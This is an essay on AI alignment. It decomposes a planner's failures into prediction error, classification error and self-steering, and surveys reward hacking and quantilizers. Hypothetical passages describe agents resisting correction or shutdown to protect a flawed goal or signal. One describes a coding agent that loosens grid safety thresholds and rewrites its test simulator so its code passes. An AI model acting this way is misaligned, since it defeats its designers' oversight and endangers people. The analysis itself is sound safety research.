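Suppose the world model describes stones only by their number, size and clarity. It correctly predicts that the liemond factory will produce 200 clear stones. The concept has been exposed only to clear stones that were diamonds, so the plan gets 200 points.

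One could call this a classification error, since the forecast contained nothing false and the concept counted any clear stone as a diamond. But the forecast left out the only fact that mattered, so one could call it a prediction error too.

To decide, the designers can let the agent examine the stones. If its instruments register that liemonds conduct heat poorly and the saved copy of the concept responds weakly, the concept could already distinguish them from diamonds, and the error was in the forecast. If the copy still gives 200 points, the formula counts this as a classification error. But if the agent describes diamonds and liemonds the same way, the designers first have to give it a richer description of stones, and then teach the concept to use it.

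A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* argued that people can't value what they can't perceive. Byrnes replied that people can value things they can't see, such as the well-being of creatures too far away ever to observe. The commenter replied that people still need some way to represent a thing to care about it. For example, someone who can't tell a genuine smile from a forced one can only care about upturned lips. Both replies seem right. An agent that can't see crystal structure through its camera can still want stones with that structure, and may test for it, but only if it can represent crystal structure.

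### Models that predict only value

MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and Atari video games, plans without a forecast that anyone can read. It uses three networks:

- The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*.
- The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a reward.
- The third estimates how valuable a hidden state is and which actions look promising.

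Engineers train MuZero's representation, dynamics and prediction functions together to get the rewards, values and choices of action right. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that the hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

Suppose the diamond agent works like this and gives the graphite press 100 points. The second network may have produced a hidden state that stands for diamonds, which would be a prediction error, or one that stands for a lump of graphite, which the third network scored too highly. The score is the same either way, and training never required the hidden state to stand for anything in particular.

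*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of this ambiguity. In a maze with a reward at the exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. A model could confuse two squares that are equally far from the exit and still get every value right. Researchers call models *value-equivalent* when they agree on values.

Engineers still build such planners. *VPFlow* (2026) trains its encoder, dynamics model and value function together, and requires only that a predicted state have the right value.

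#### Checking a forecast nobody can read

The test for prediction error still works after the agent has carried out the plan. The first network encodes the real result, and the third network scores it. Subtracting that score from the score of the predicted hidden state gives C(M(p)) − C(T(p)). Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, made this comparison in five games and found that the errors generally grew as the model predicted further ahead.

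*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) instead compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards the game gave. The game's rewards are the designers' standard, so this comparison measures the whole gap between the model's predictions and that standard, but can't show which part of the planner caused it. The gap grew as the actions became less like those in the training data. MuZero's search partly avoids the problem because its estimate of which actions look promising steers it toward actions where the model is more accurate.

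Designers can inspect a forecast before the planner acts on it by training a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. Guei and colleagues trained one with MuZero, and it had little effect on how well MuZero played overall. The decoded Go boards were mostly accurate, but in the Atari game Breakout the ball was missing even from decoded pictures of the current screen. The hidden state may have left out the ball, or the decoder may have failed to recover it.

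The project page for *Demystifying MuZero Planning* shows a search in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Some of the hidden states in the search correspond to no legal position and decode to blurred boards, yet the value estimates stay consistent well past the end of the game. A plausible value estimate therefore doesn't prove that the planner has a coherent forecast.

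#### What several goals reveal

If a planner can pursue several goals, designers can compare its scores to help identify an error. Suppose the press can produce a diamond, a liemond or a lump of graphite, and the agent scores it with two concepts. "Diamond" gives one point for a diamond or a liemond. "Scratches sapphire" gives one point only for a diamond. If the press scores 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second, the agent must expect a diamond with probability 0.2, a liemond with probability 0.7 and graphite with probability 0.1. So 0.7 of the 0.9 came from classifying liemonds as diamonds. The designers couldn't have known this from the first score alone.

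Letcher and colleagues use the same idea to extract a world model from an agent's values. Each goal gives one equation about what the agent expects to happen. In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough to recover the model for almost every possible reward function. With chance, the designers generally need as many goals as there are states. Adding more policies or discount rates for the same goal doesn't generally help.

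In practice, a few goals may be enough to extract an accurate world model from agents. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. The agents' values were quite inaccurate, but the world model extracted from them was very accurate. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at new tasks, including reaching a target velocity, which the original agents had never trained for. The method requires knowing each state's reward under each goal, and it doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings.

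Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, need only the agent's choices. They offer it a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and its first action reveals which way is more likely to succeed. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to n steps, the estimate of a transition with probability P is off by at most

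√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This is about 7 percentage points for a perfect agent, goals of up to 101 steps and a probability of 50%. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The proof also assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely.

These results suggest that a planner with a replaceable goal, which Wentworth's proposal requires, would be easier to diagnose than one trained for a single purpose. Its designers could have it score the same plan with several concepts whose responses they understood.

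### A persuasive argument inside a plan

Suppose one of the agent's plans is to ask a brilliant salesman for advice. To forecast the result, the world model simulates his speech in detail. By the end of the simulated speech, before the agent has spoken to anyone, the plan has a score of 1,000, although it would produce only a crate of glass.

All three errors could explain this:

- The speech may have changed the forecast, so that the world model now predicts diamonds. This is a prediction error.
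- The forecast may still be a crate of glass, which the concept would overrate even without the speech. This is a classification error.
- The forecast may be a crate of glass that the concept would normally score at zero, but the concept responds strongly while the speech is fresh. This is self-steering, even though the agent never meant to influence itself.

To tell whether the speech was affecting the agent's concept or its forecast, the designers can remove the speech from the predicted outcome and have a fresh copy of the agent score what remains. If the outcome is glass and the score drops to zero, the speech was affecting the concept. They can also have the fresh copy forecast the result of following the salesman's advice without simulating his justification. If it predicts glass where the original agent predicted diamonds, the speech was affecting the forecast.

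Saving a copy of the concept alone might not be enough. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in the language model Gemma 3 that distinguished true answers from false ones. They fitted it to general questions. Some of these followed an instruction to give the opposite of the real answer, so that the pattern wouldn't just track which answer the model was supposed to give. Then they replayed a conversation in which a model starts by discussing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

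The pattern still worked fairly well for general questions, but it reversed for questions about the conversation, so that false answers looked "true". Neither the network's weights nor the researchers' measure had changed. In a scripted argument about whether the model was conscious, the pattern flipped back and forth as the model played each side. A designer who saved this pattern and applied it mid-conversation would get the same reversed answers, and would have to evaluate the outcome in an empty conversation too.

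Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. Stories clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect, so an agent might resist a salesman better if it represented him as fictional. Larger versions of Gemma showed bigger changes than smaller ones, which is less reassuring. The experiments didn't show that the pattern caused the model's answers, and the model wasn't using the pattern to choose plans.

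### Learning that changes the concept

An agent can also change its concept without persuasion or tampering. Suppose it takes a gemology course because it predicts that better methods will let it grow 60 diamonds. The course uses trade catalogues that list liemonds alongside diamonds, and the agent's concept gradually comes to include liemonds. The agent then builds the liemond factory.

If the agent's original concept gave the course 60 points and would have led the agent to choose it anyway, the course itself involved no self-steering. If the agent chose the course because it expected a stronger activation afterwards, the extra score came from self-steering. The designers can check which case applies by scoring the course with a copy of the concept from before the agent planned it. They don't need to know whether the agent intended to change its concept.

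The factory is harder to classify because the type of error depends on when the designers saved their copy of the agent's concept. If they saved it just before the agent planned the factory, the factory scores 200 points under that copy, and the failure is a classification error. If they saved it before the course, the factory scores zero, and the same 200 points count as self-steering. The later copy fits the definition of current-concept evaluation better, because it records the concept the agent had when it made the decision. The earlier copy instead measures how far the agent has drifted since the designers last approved its concept.

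An old copy is also a poor standard if the concept has improved. Suppose the original concept counted liemonds, and the course taught the agent to exclude them. The agent now correctly scores the factory at zero, but the old copy scores it at 200. The formula then gives −200 points of self-steering and 200 points of classification error, although the agent has made no mistake.

In the comments, Byrnes says he wants an AI to welcome changes to its values if those values are bad and resist changes if they are good. He feels the same way about himself. He avoids tobacco because he might become addicted, but he is happy for marriage and parenthood to change him. Comparing an agent's old and new concepts shows that something changed, but the designers need their own standard to decide whether the change was an improvement.

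People may not agree on that standard even for a child who loves sweets, eats too many and feels sick. In Byrnes's account, the child really valued eating lots of sweets, and the brain's reward system then changed that value. The commenter thinks the child's taste for sweets served its health all along, though the child didn't know it. In terms of the three errors, they disagree about whether the child's original concept was wrong.

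### Gaming someone else's score

Suppose the designers pay an outside appraiser to grade the agent's stones, and give the agent the goal of earning high grades. The agent learns how the appraiser's software works and makes worthless stones that get top marks. It predicts the grades correctly, its concept of a high grade is accurate, and it doesn't alter its own activations. If high grades were the intended target, all three errors are zero, and the designers' mistake was choosing that target. Real AI agents have also exploited flaws in the way their tasks were scored.

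The appraiser made a classification error by giving worthless stones top marks, but the agent may have known exactly what the stones were. Similarly, the reward model experiments described earlier show how a learned scorer misclassifies text, and the writer that exploits the scorer needn't share its mistake.

The verdict does change if the designers meant to aim the planner at its "diamond" concept and picked "stone with a high grade" by accident. The agent would behave the same way, but applying the formula would now mean comparing its score with the number of real diamonds, which gives a classification error. Examining the agent wouldn't show which error occurred, so one has to ask the designers what they intended.

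### Byrnes's failure modes and the burrito

Byrnes's post doesn't list wrong forecasts as a separate problem, but he came close to doing so in the comments. The commenter had pointed out that people often deceive themselves about what they value. For example, some bodybuilders inject an oil called synthol, which makes their arms bulge without adding muscle. Byrnes replied that he wanted to separate three failure modes:

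| Byrnes's failure mode | Closest error here | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A: the designers attach a high value to the wrong concept | Classification error | Classification error also includes flaws in the right concept |
| B: the AI acts on short-term preferences and does badly by its long-term ones | None | A planner with one concept has no such conflict |
| C: ignorance or confusion leads the AI to decisions that don't satisfy its long-term preferences | Prediction error | "Confusion" could also include a corrupted evaluation |

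The two lists also use different standards. Byrnes judges A by what the designers wanted and B and C by what the AI wants, whereas the three errors all contribute to a gap between the planner's score and the designers' standard. By Byrnes's standard, someone who wants strange-looking arms and injects synthol has made no mistake, although a friend might call the preference unwise. His list omits self-steering because he had already argued in the post that the AI wouldn't choose to deceive itself.

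The commenter didn't think these distinctions "cleave reality at the joints". Suppose someone imagines a delicious burrito, buys it and enjoys it, then is violently ill for four hours and never wants another from that stand. All three of Byrnes's descriptions seem to fit, because the buyer put a short-term pleasure first, failed to satisfy their preferences and valued the wrong thing. The commenter thought the important point was that the buyer chose on the basis of "false advertising". What they imagined left out part of what would happen, and an accurate picture would have changed what they wanted.

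This is a good objection to treating the categories as mutually exclusive, but the story leaves out what the buyer expected. If they expected to stay well, they made a prediction error. If they imagined only the meal, their forecast was true but too short. If they knew they would probably be ill and bought the meal anyway, B fits best. Asking them before they bought it what they expected the next four hours to be like could distinguish these cases.

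False advertising also doesn't explain the liemond factory, because the agent has an accurate picture of the factory and still wants to build it. The commenter would probably say a desire can serve some deeper purpose the agent hasn't noticed. They compare this to someone who wants to drive to a store and usually loses interest on hearing it is closed.

That may be true of people. The illness changed what the burrito buyer wanted. But an AI whose values the designers edit only once, as Byrnes proposes, might have no deeper purpose that would give it a reason to reject liemonds, even if it pictured them accurately. It would also have no experience like the illness to teach it to stop making them.

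### When the split is a fact about the machine

How we describe the planner's parts sometimes affects how the gap between the planner's score and the designers' standard is divided among the three errors, but it doesn't affect the total gap.

The difference between a world-model error and a concept error is a fact about the machine if people can compare the world model's forecast with the real outcome, and if the designers can replace the world model or the concept without changing the other. Jia and colleagues came close to replacing only the world model when they changed just its numerical precision and counted how many more plans it evaluated incorrectly. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) describes another system, Dreamer, which learns a reward predictor alongside its model of the dynamics and so has at least two parts to test.

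Separate networks don't necessarily do separate jobs, though. In the discussion *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?*, one participant described an agent whose action network learns during training to avoid plans that would exploit flaws in its value network. Testing the value network alone would find flaws that don't affect the agent's behaviour, at least until the agent enters a new environment where its training no longer keeps it from exploiting them. Another participant doubted that an agent has a distinct planning part, because everything it has learned contributes to its planning.

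If a planner has only ever produced scores for one goal, which error it made can depend on how we describe it. We might say that it expected diamonds, or that it expected graphite and overrated it. If both descriptions fit all its scores and nothing inside the planner favours either, there is no fact about which error it made. Training the planner on more goals can create such a fact, even if it has no separate world model, because fewer descriptions will then fit all its scores.

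Even when the parts are easy to separate, the designers still have to decide which version of the concept to treat as current and what they wanted it to pick out. When two errors overlap, they also have to choose which part of the formula to replace first.

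## How dangerous each error is, and what the wrong remedy does

An agent that presses graphite and gets a worthless lump will probably change its methods, because it has fewer diamonds than it wanted. An agent that fills a warehouse with liemonds has also made no diamonds, but its failure is likely to grow, because it has everything it wanted and will probably keep making them.

| | Prediction error | Classification error | Self-steering |
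|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent lose by its own standard? | Usually | No | Not if it scores plans by later activation |
| What could alert it? | A result that differs from the forecast | Only other information about what the designers meant | Nothing, once the signal reads its maximum |
| What does greater capability do? | Usually shrinks the error but raises the stakes | Increases the harm | Makes tampering easier and the agent harder to stop |
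| What does failure look like? | Wasted effort, occasionally a disaster | Efficient pursuit of the wrong thing | Idleness or self-defence |

### Bad forecasts

An agent has a reason to correct its forecasts only to the extent that mistakes would make it lose something it values. Suppose an agent that cares only about diamonds thinks there is a 10% chance that the press will explode, which would destroy equipment worth two diamonds and kill a hundred people. It expects to lose 0.2 diamonds, so it won't give up more than that for an inspection. If the real chance is 90%, an explosion surprises the agent because its forecast was wrong, but it checked so little because its concept leaves out the people.

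More capable agents usually predict better, but they also compare more plans, which gives their remaining errors more chances to affect which plan they choose. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in a simulated robot in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. The robot generated up to 75 short action sequences, a second simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers then added flaws to the second simulator, such as an arm that responded too strongly.

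With accurate predictions, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With flawed predictions, safe completion still rose to 47.0%, but violations fell only to 9.1%. So on average, searching helped even when the predictions were flawed. In one group of human-safety tasks, though, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group because it showed the problem clearly, so it isn't typical.

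Most bad forecasts waste some of an agent's time and graphite, but a single irreversible act, like heating the diamonds in an open furnace, can make it lose all of its diamonds.

### Getting the wrong thing efficiently

The diamond agent would let its designers correct its chemistry, but it has a reason to stop them from correcting its concept. It would give up as many as 159 of the factory's 200 liemonds to prevent that correction, because the remaining 41 would still outnumber the 40 diamonds it would buy with a corrected concept.

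Greater capability makes an error in the objective more dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that is assumed to know exactly what each of its policies would lead to, and so makes no prediction errors, but that maximizes an imperfect substitute for what its designers want. Under the paper's conditions, the agent's extraordinary competence causes the catastrophe, since random behaviour would be safe.

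One example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any code change accepted.

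### Guarding a full signal

An agent that has taped a photograph of diamonds over its camera needs little from the world. If it cares only about its activation right now, it will probably sit there until somebody removes the photograph, and its designers will lose little more than a useful machine.

The agent behaves differently if it cares about its activation over a long future. Suppose it gets 1,000 points a day and has a one in a thousand chance each day of being switched off. It can expect to run for 1,000 days and collect a million points. Halving the risk raises that to two million, and halving it again raises it to four million. The agent always has a reason to reduce the risk further, which is how the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box came to care only about survival. People who might switch it off are then a threat, even though it has no other reason to oppose them.

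A planner that misleads itself with impossible states has no such motive. It acts on a plan that its world model would rule out, so the danger is closer to that of a bad forecast.

### How wrong can a concept safely be?

If classification errors get worse with capability, one might conclude that a powerful agent needs a perfect concept. Alex Turner disagrees. He thinks that an AI with Rohin Shah's present values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would reach after long reflection. Plenty of people love their mothers, he points out, without there being one exactly correct way to do it. He also imagines a value that controls all his decisions whenever he sees a certain QR code and is otherwise inactive. His life would probably go much as before. (This depends on nobody having a reason to show him the code.)

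Shah agrees about his own values, because he thinks the gap between his present goals and his considered ones is small. But he thinks the danger depends on the size of the gap, and that ordinary training could produce a large one. Designers who want an agent to make diamonds might accidentally reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward thoughts like "this will make pretty, transparent rocks". Those thoughts did lead to diamonds during training, but the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

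Wentworth is the most pessimistic of the three about small errors. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he expects that aiming a superintelligence slightly off target would mean "game over". He is much less worried about using his method on moderately intelligent systems, and he thinks most rival schemes are meant for such systems anyway.

The share of cases a concept gets wrong is a poor measure of the size of the gap. If a concept fails to recognize brown diamonds, which make up a third of all stones, an agent using it still produces plenty of clear diamonds. But an agent whose concept is right about every material except liemonds may produce no diamonds at all. Turner and Shah can both be right about their own examples, because Turner's are mostly of values with something missing or a harmless quirk added, while Shah's is quartz, which is cheap, plentiful and not diamond.

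Marklund and colleagues offer an argument that the gap will usually be too large. They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designers' wishes a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × d(V ‖ v).

Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome for which that chance is highest. V is the lowest acceptable performance, and v is roughly the performance of an agent that pursues an arbitrary goal. The function d measures how different two probabilities are. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the designers must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more information, with terabytes to specify one outcome and millions or billions of fallback outcomes to list.

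The theorem assumes that learning the worth of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argues less formally that the amount of information needed to specify the goal would remain enormous. But someone who accepts the natural abstraction hypothesis will reject the assumption. If the AI has already learned "diamond", the designers only have to point to it, and picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits. The theorem is therefore a strong warning about goals built up outcome by outcome, but a weaker one about goals taken from a learned concept.

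### Three remedies and three errors

| Remedy | Effect on prediction error | Effect on classification error | Effect on self-steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better world model | Reduces it | Makes liemond production more reliable | Makes tampering more reliable |
| Better concept | None: the agent still expects the press to work | Reduces it | None: the agent can rewire a perfect concept too |
| Current-concept evaluation | None: the forecast stays wrong | None, and the agent has a reason to protect the flawed concept | Removes the reward for rewiring |

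Better forecasts can turn a useful agent into a harmful one if poor forecasts had kept it from acting on a faulty concept. Suppose the agent knows so little chemistry that it gives the liemond factory a 10% chance of working. The factory is then worth 0.1 × 200 = 20 points, so the agent buys the jeweller's forty diamonds, as the designers wanted. If the designers improve its world model and its estimate rises to 90%, the factory is worth 180 points and the agent makes liemonds instead.

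They could easily make this mistake, because forecasts are the easiest part to check and improve. Each improvement would show up in test results, but the flaw in the concept might go unnoticed until the agent was competent enough to act on it. This is a reason to examine the concept before making the planner much better at carrying out its plans.

Khattar and colleagues tried the opposite mismatch by changing the scoring to deal with bad forecasts. They distinguish two ways the robot can choose an unsafe action. It may predict the violation but accept it because the action makes so much progress, in which case the weights in the score are at fault. Or it may wrongly predict that the action is safe. So they tested a rule that discards every action with a predicted violation and then picks the best of the rest, never trading safety for progress.

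The rule stops the robot from accepting a violation it predicts, but cannot catch an unsafe action that the robot predicts is safe. When the predicted positions of objects were noisy, the robot chose such an action in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. Adjusting the weights between safety and progress helped in the human-safety tasks. With the new weights, safe completion rose from 80% with 30 candidates to 86% with 75. Across all the held-out tasks, the adjustment barely changed the results for an over-responsive arm and worsened them for an under-responsive one.

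Current-concept evaluation is a good remedy for rewiring, but applied to a planner with a bad concept it can make the mistake permanent. An agent that scored plans by its later activation would have no attachment to liemonds as such, and might let its designers change the concept if the new one would fire just as strongly. (It would be dangerous for other reasons.)

### Searching less hard

All these remedies require the designers to know which error they have. They can also limit how strongly the planner selects for a high score, so that errors of any kind have less influence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this as a complement to better oversight, because it might prevent failures that nobody detects during training. The hope is that finding a way to cheat takes more searching than finding a decent honest plan.

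The simplest version is a *satisficer*, which takes the first plan that scores above some threshold. But that plan might be to build a powerful maximizer. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* instead. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designers start with a distribution of plans they trust, such as the plans a human might make, weighted by how likely a human is to make them. The agent ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If people hardly ever respond to a problem by building a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do it either.

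No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. So if a plan's hidden harm can't be negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent imitated the distribution. With q = 0.01, a disaster that happens once in a million human plans happens at most once in 10,000 of the agent's plans. The limit holds whether the disaster comes from a bad forecast, a bad concept or tampering.

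Suppose one in a thousand of the jeweller's plans is a scheme to make liemonds, and the agent scores these schemes above all the other plans. The number of diamonds the other plans produce is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and the agent correctly predicts how many each will produce.

| q | Chance of a liemond scheme | Average number of real diamonds |
|---|---|---|
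| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.1% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 37 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 42 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

Some selection doubles the yield, but too much destroys it. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, optimizing even an objective with very little information can beat the best uninformed behaviour if the designers limit the optimization enough. The proof shows that a suitable limit and objective exist, but not how to find them.

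#### When the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the limit on loss is useful. Suppose the agent's score leaves out something the designers care about, and that including it could only lower a plan's score. If including it would lower scores by k on average under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer's average real performance is at least its average score minus k/q. With k = 0.5 diamonds, q = 0.1 and an average score of 38, its average real performance is at least 33 diamonds.

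If the omission can also make a plan better, by any amount, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Suppose half of all plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. For an imitator, these cancel out on average, but a quantilizer loses 1,000 every time if the highest-scoring plans all come from the harmful half.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so a robot trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers outperformed maximizers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. The quantilizers were learned approximations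 trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, which may partly explain the weaker results.

Long plans cause another problem if the agent quantilizes every step separately, because the increases in probability multiply. Suppose a disaster takes five unusual steps in a row, each with a chance of one in a thousand under the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, the chance of each step can rise to one in ten, and the chance of all five can rise from one in 10¹⁵ to one in 100,000. Quantilizing over whole plans would raise the chance of disaster at most a hundredfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions in a world with finitely many states and gives a polynomial-time method for computing the policy, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

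#### Newer forms of soft optimization

Quantilizers have reappeared in work on language models, where the trusted distribution is the model's own. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, looked for the best way to choose among sampled answers without drifting too far from the model's usual ones. Their solution is to choose at random from the top 1/M of answers by score, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

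They judge a method by how often its answer beats a random answer from the model. Let ε be the rate at which the score and the true standard disagree about two random answers. With enough samples, their proof implies a true win rate of at least

1 − 1/(2M) − Mε.

With ε = 0.005, the best choice is M = 10, which guarantees a 90% win rate. With M = 100, the guarantee falls to 49.5%, no better than a random answer. For a fixed M, drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee, whereas ordinary best-of-N selection becomes more vulnerable as N grows. But a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are, so an agent that beats a typical plan 90% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the other 10%.

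Another method keeps all the candidates but makes high-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. In Khattar and colleagues' version, the chance of choosing an action with score R is proportional to exp(βR/σ), where σ is the usual spread of scores. With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the method gets closer to always choosing the top-scoring action. The table shows the rate of safe completion with 75 candidates, using the best setting they highlight for each flaw. Without any selection, the robot's rate was 43.8%.

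| Flaw in the predictions | Always the top score | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm under-responds | 48.7% | 53.0% (β = 16) |
| Arm over-responds | 47.8% | 52.2% (β = 8) |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% (β = 2) |

Violations also fell, by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. These gains are modest, and each flaw needed a different β. With β = 0.5, the robot lost most of the benefit of selection.

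#### Finding the right strength

Designers who could see the true results could easily choose a selection strength. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a method for finding the strength at which real quality peaks, but it needs examples with true scores as well as flawed ones. They also state that real quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger, which would make the peak easy to find. This holds if quality changes direction at most once as the flawed score rises, but a concept with several flaws at different scores could produce several peaks.

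Tests on weak planners may not reveal how stronger ones will fail. *Embedded Agency* warns that different kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger, so a designer who has dealt with one may not have seen the next. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and loss of control would be irreversible. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to agents with unreliable rewards, leaves open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

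A limit that is too strict also loses real value. In a simulation by Kwa and colleagues with normal errors independent of value, real value kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 65,536. A quantilizer would have sacrificed some of that value for unnecessary protection.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) tries to avoid a permanent sacrifice. Its agent optimizes at full strength most of the time, but the optimizing policy loses control whenever its expected value falls to a low threshold. The paper proves that the policy loses control in certain situations where the past may be a poor guide. But if an agent had made liemonds for years without trouble, its expected value would probably not fall to the threshold.

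#### Which plans to trust

*Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions come from, and the question is hardest to answer for the goals that matter most. A jeweller's plans are a sensible starting point for getting forty diamonds, but people have no comparable record of plans for making human flourishing permanent. If only one in a billion human plans is good enough, q has to be around one in a billion for the quantilizer to find such a plan reliably. At that setting, an equally rare disaster could become almost certain, and the quantilizer offers no useful protection.

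In practice the agent would also have to learn the distribution from examples, and could get it wrong. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines agents that have to stay close to a learned imitation of a trusted person. An uncertain imitator gives some probability to strange acts the person would never perform, because it hasn't ruled them out, and the agent can exploit this. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that follows the principle "Don't do anything I *might* never do". Staying close to this imitator gives at least as much protection as staying close to the real person, but in an extreme case the imitator would rule out every action.
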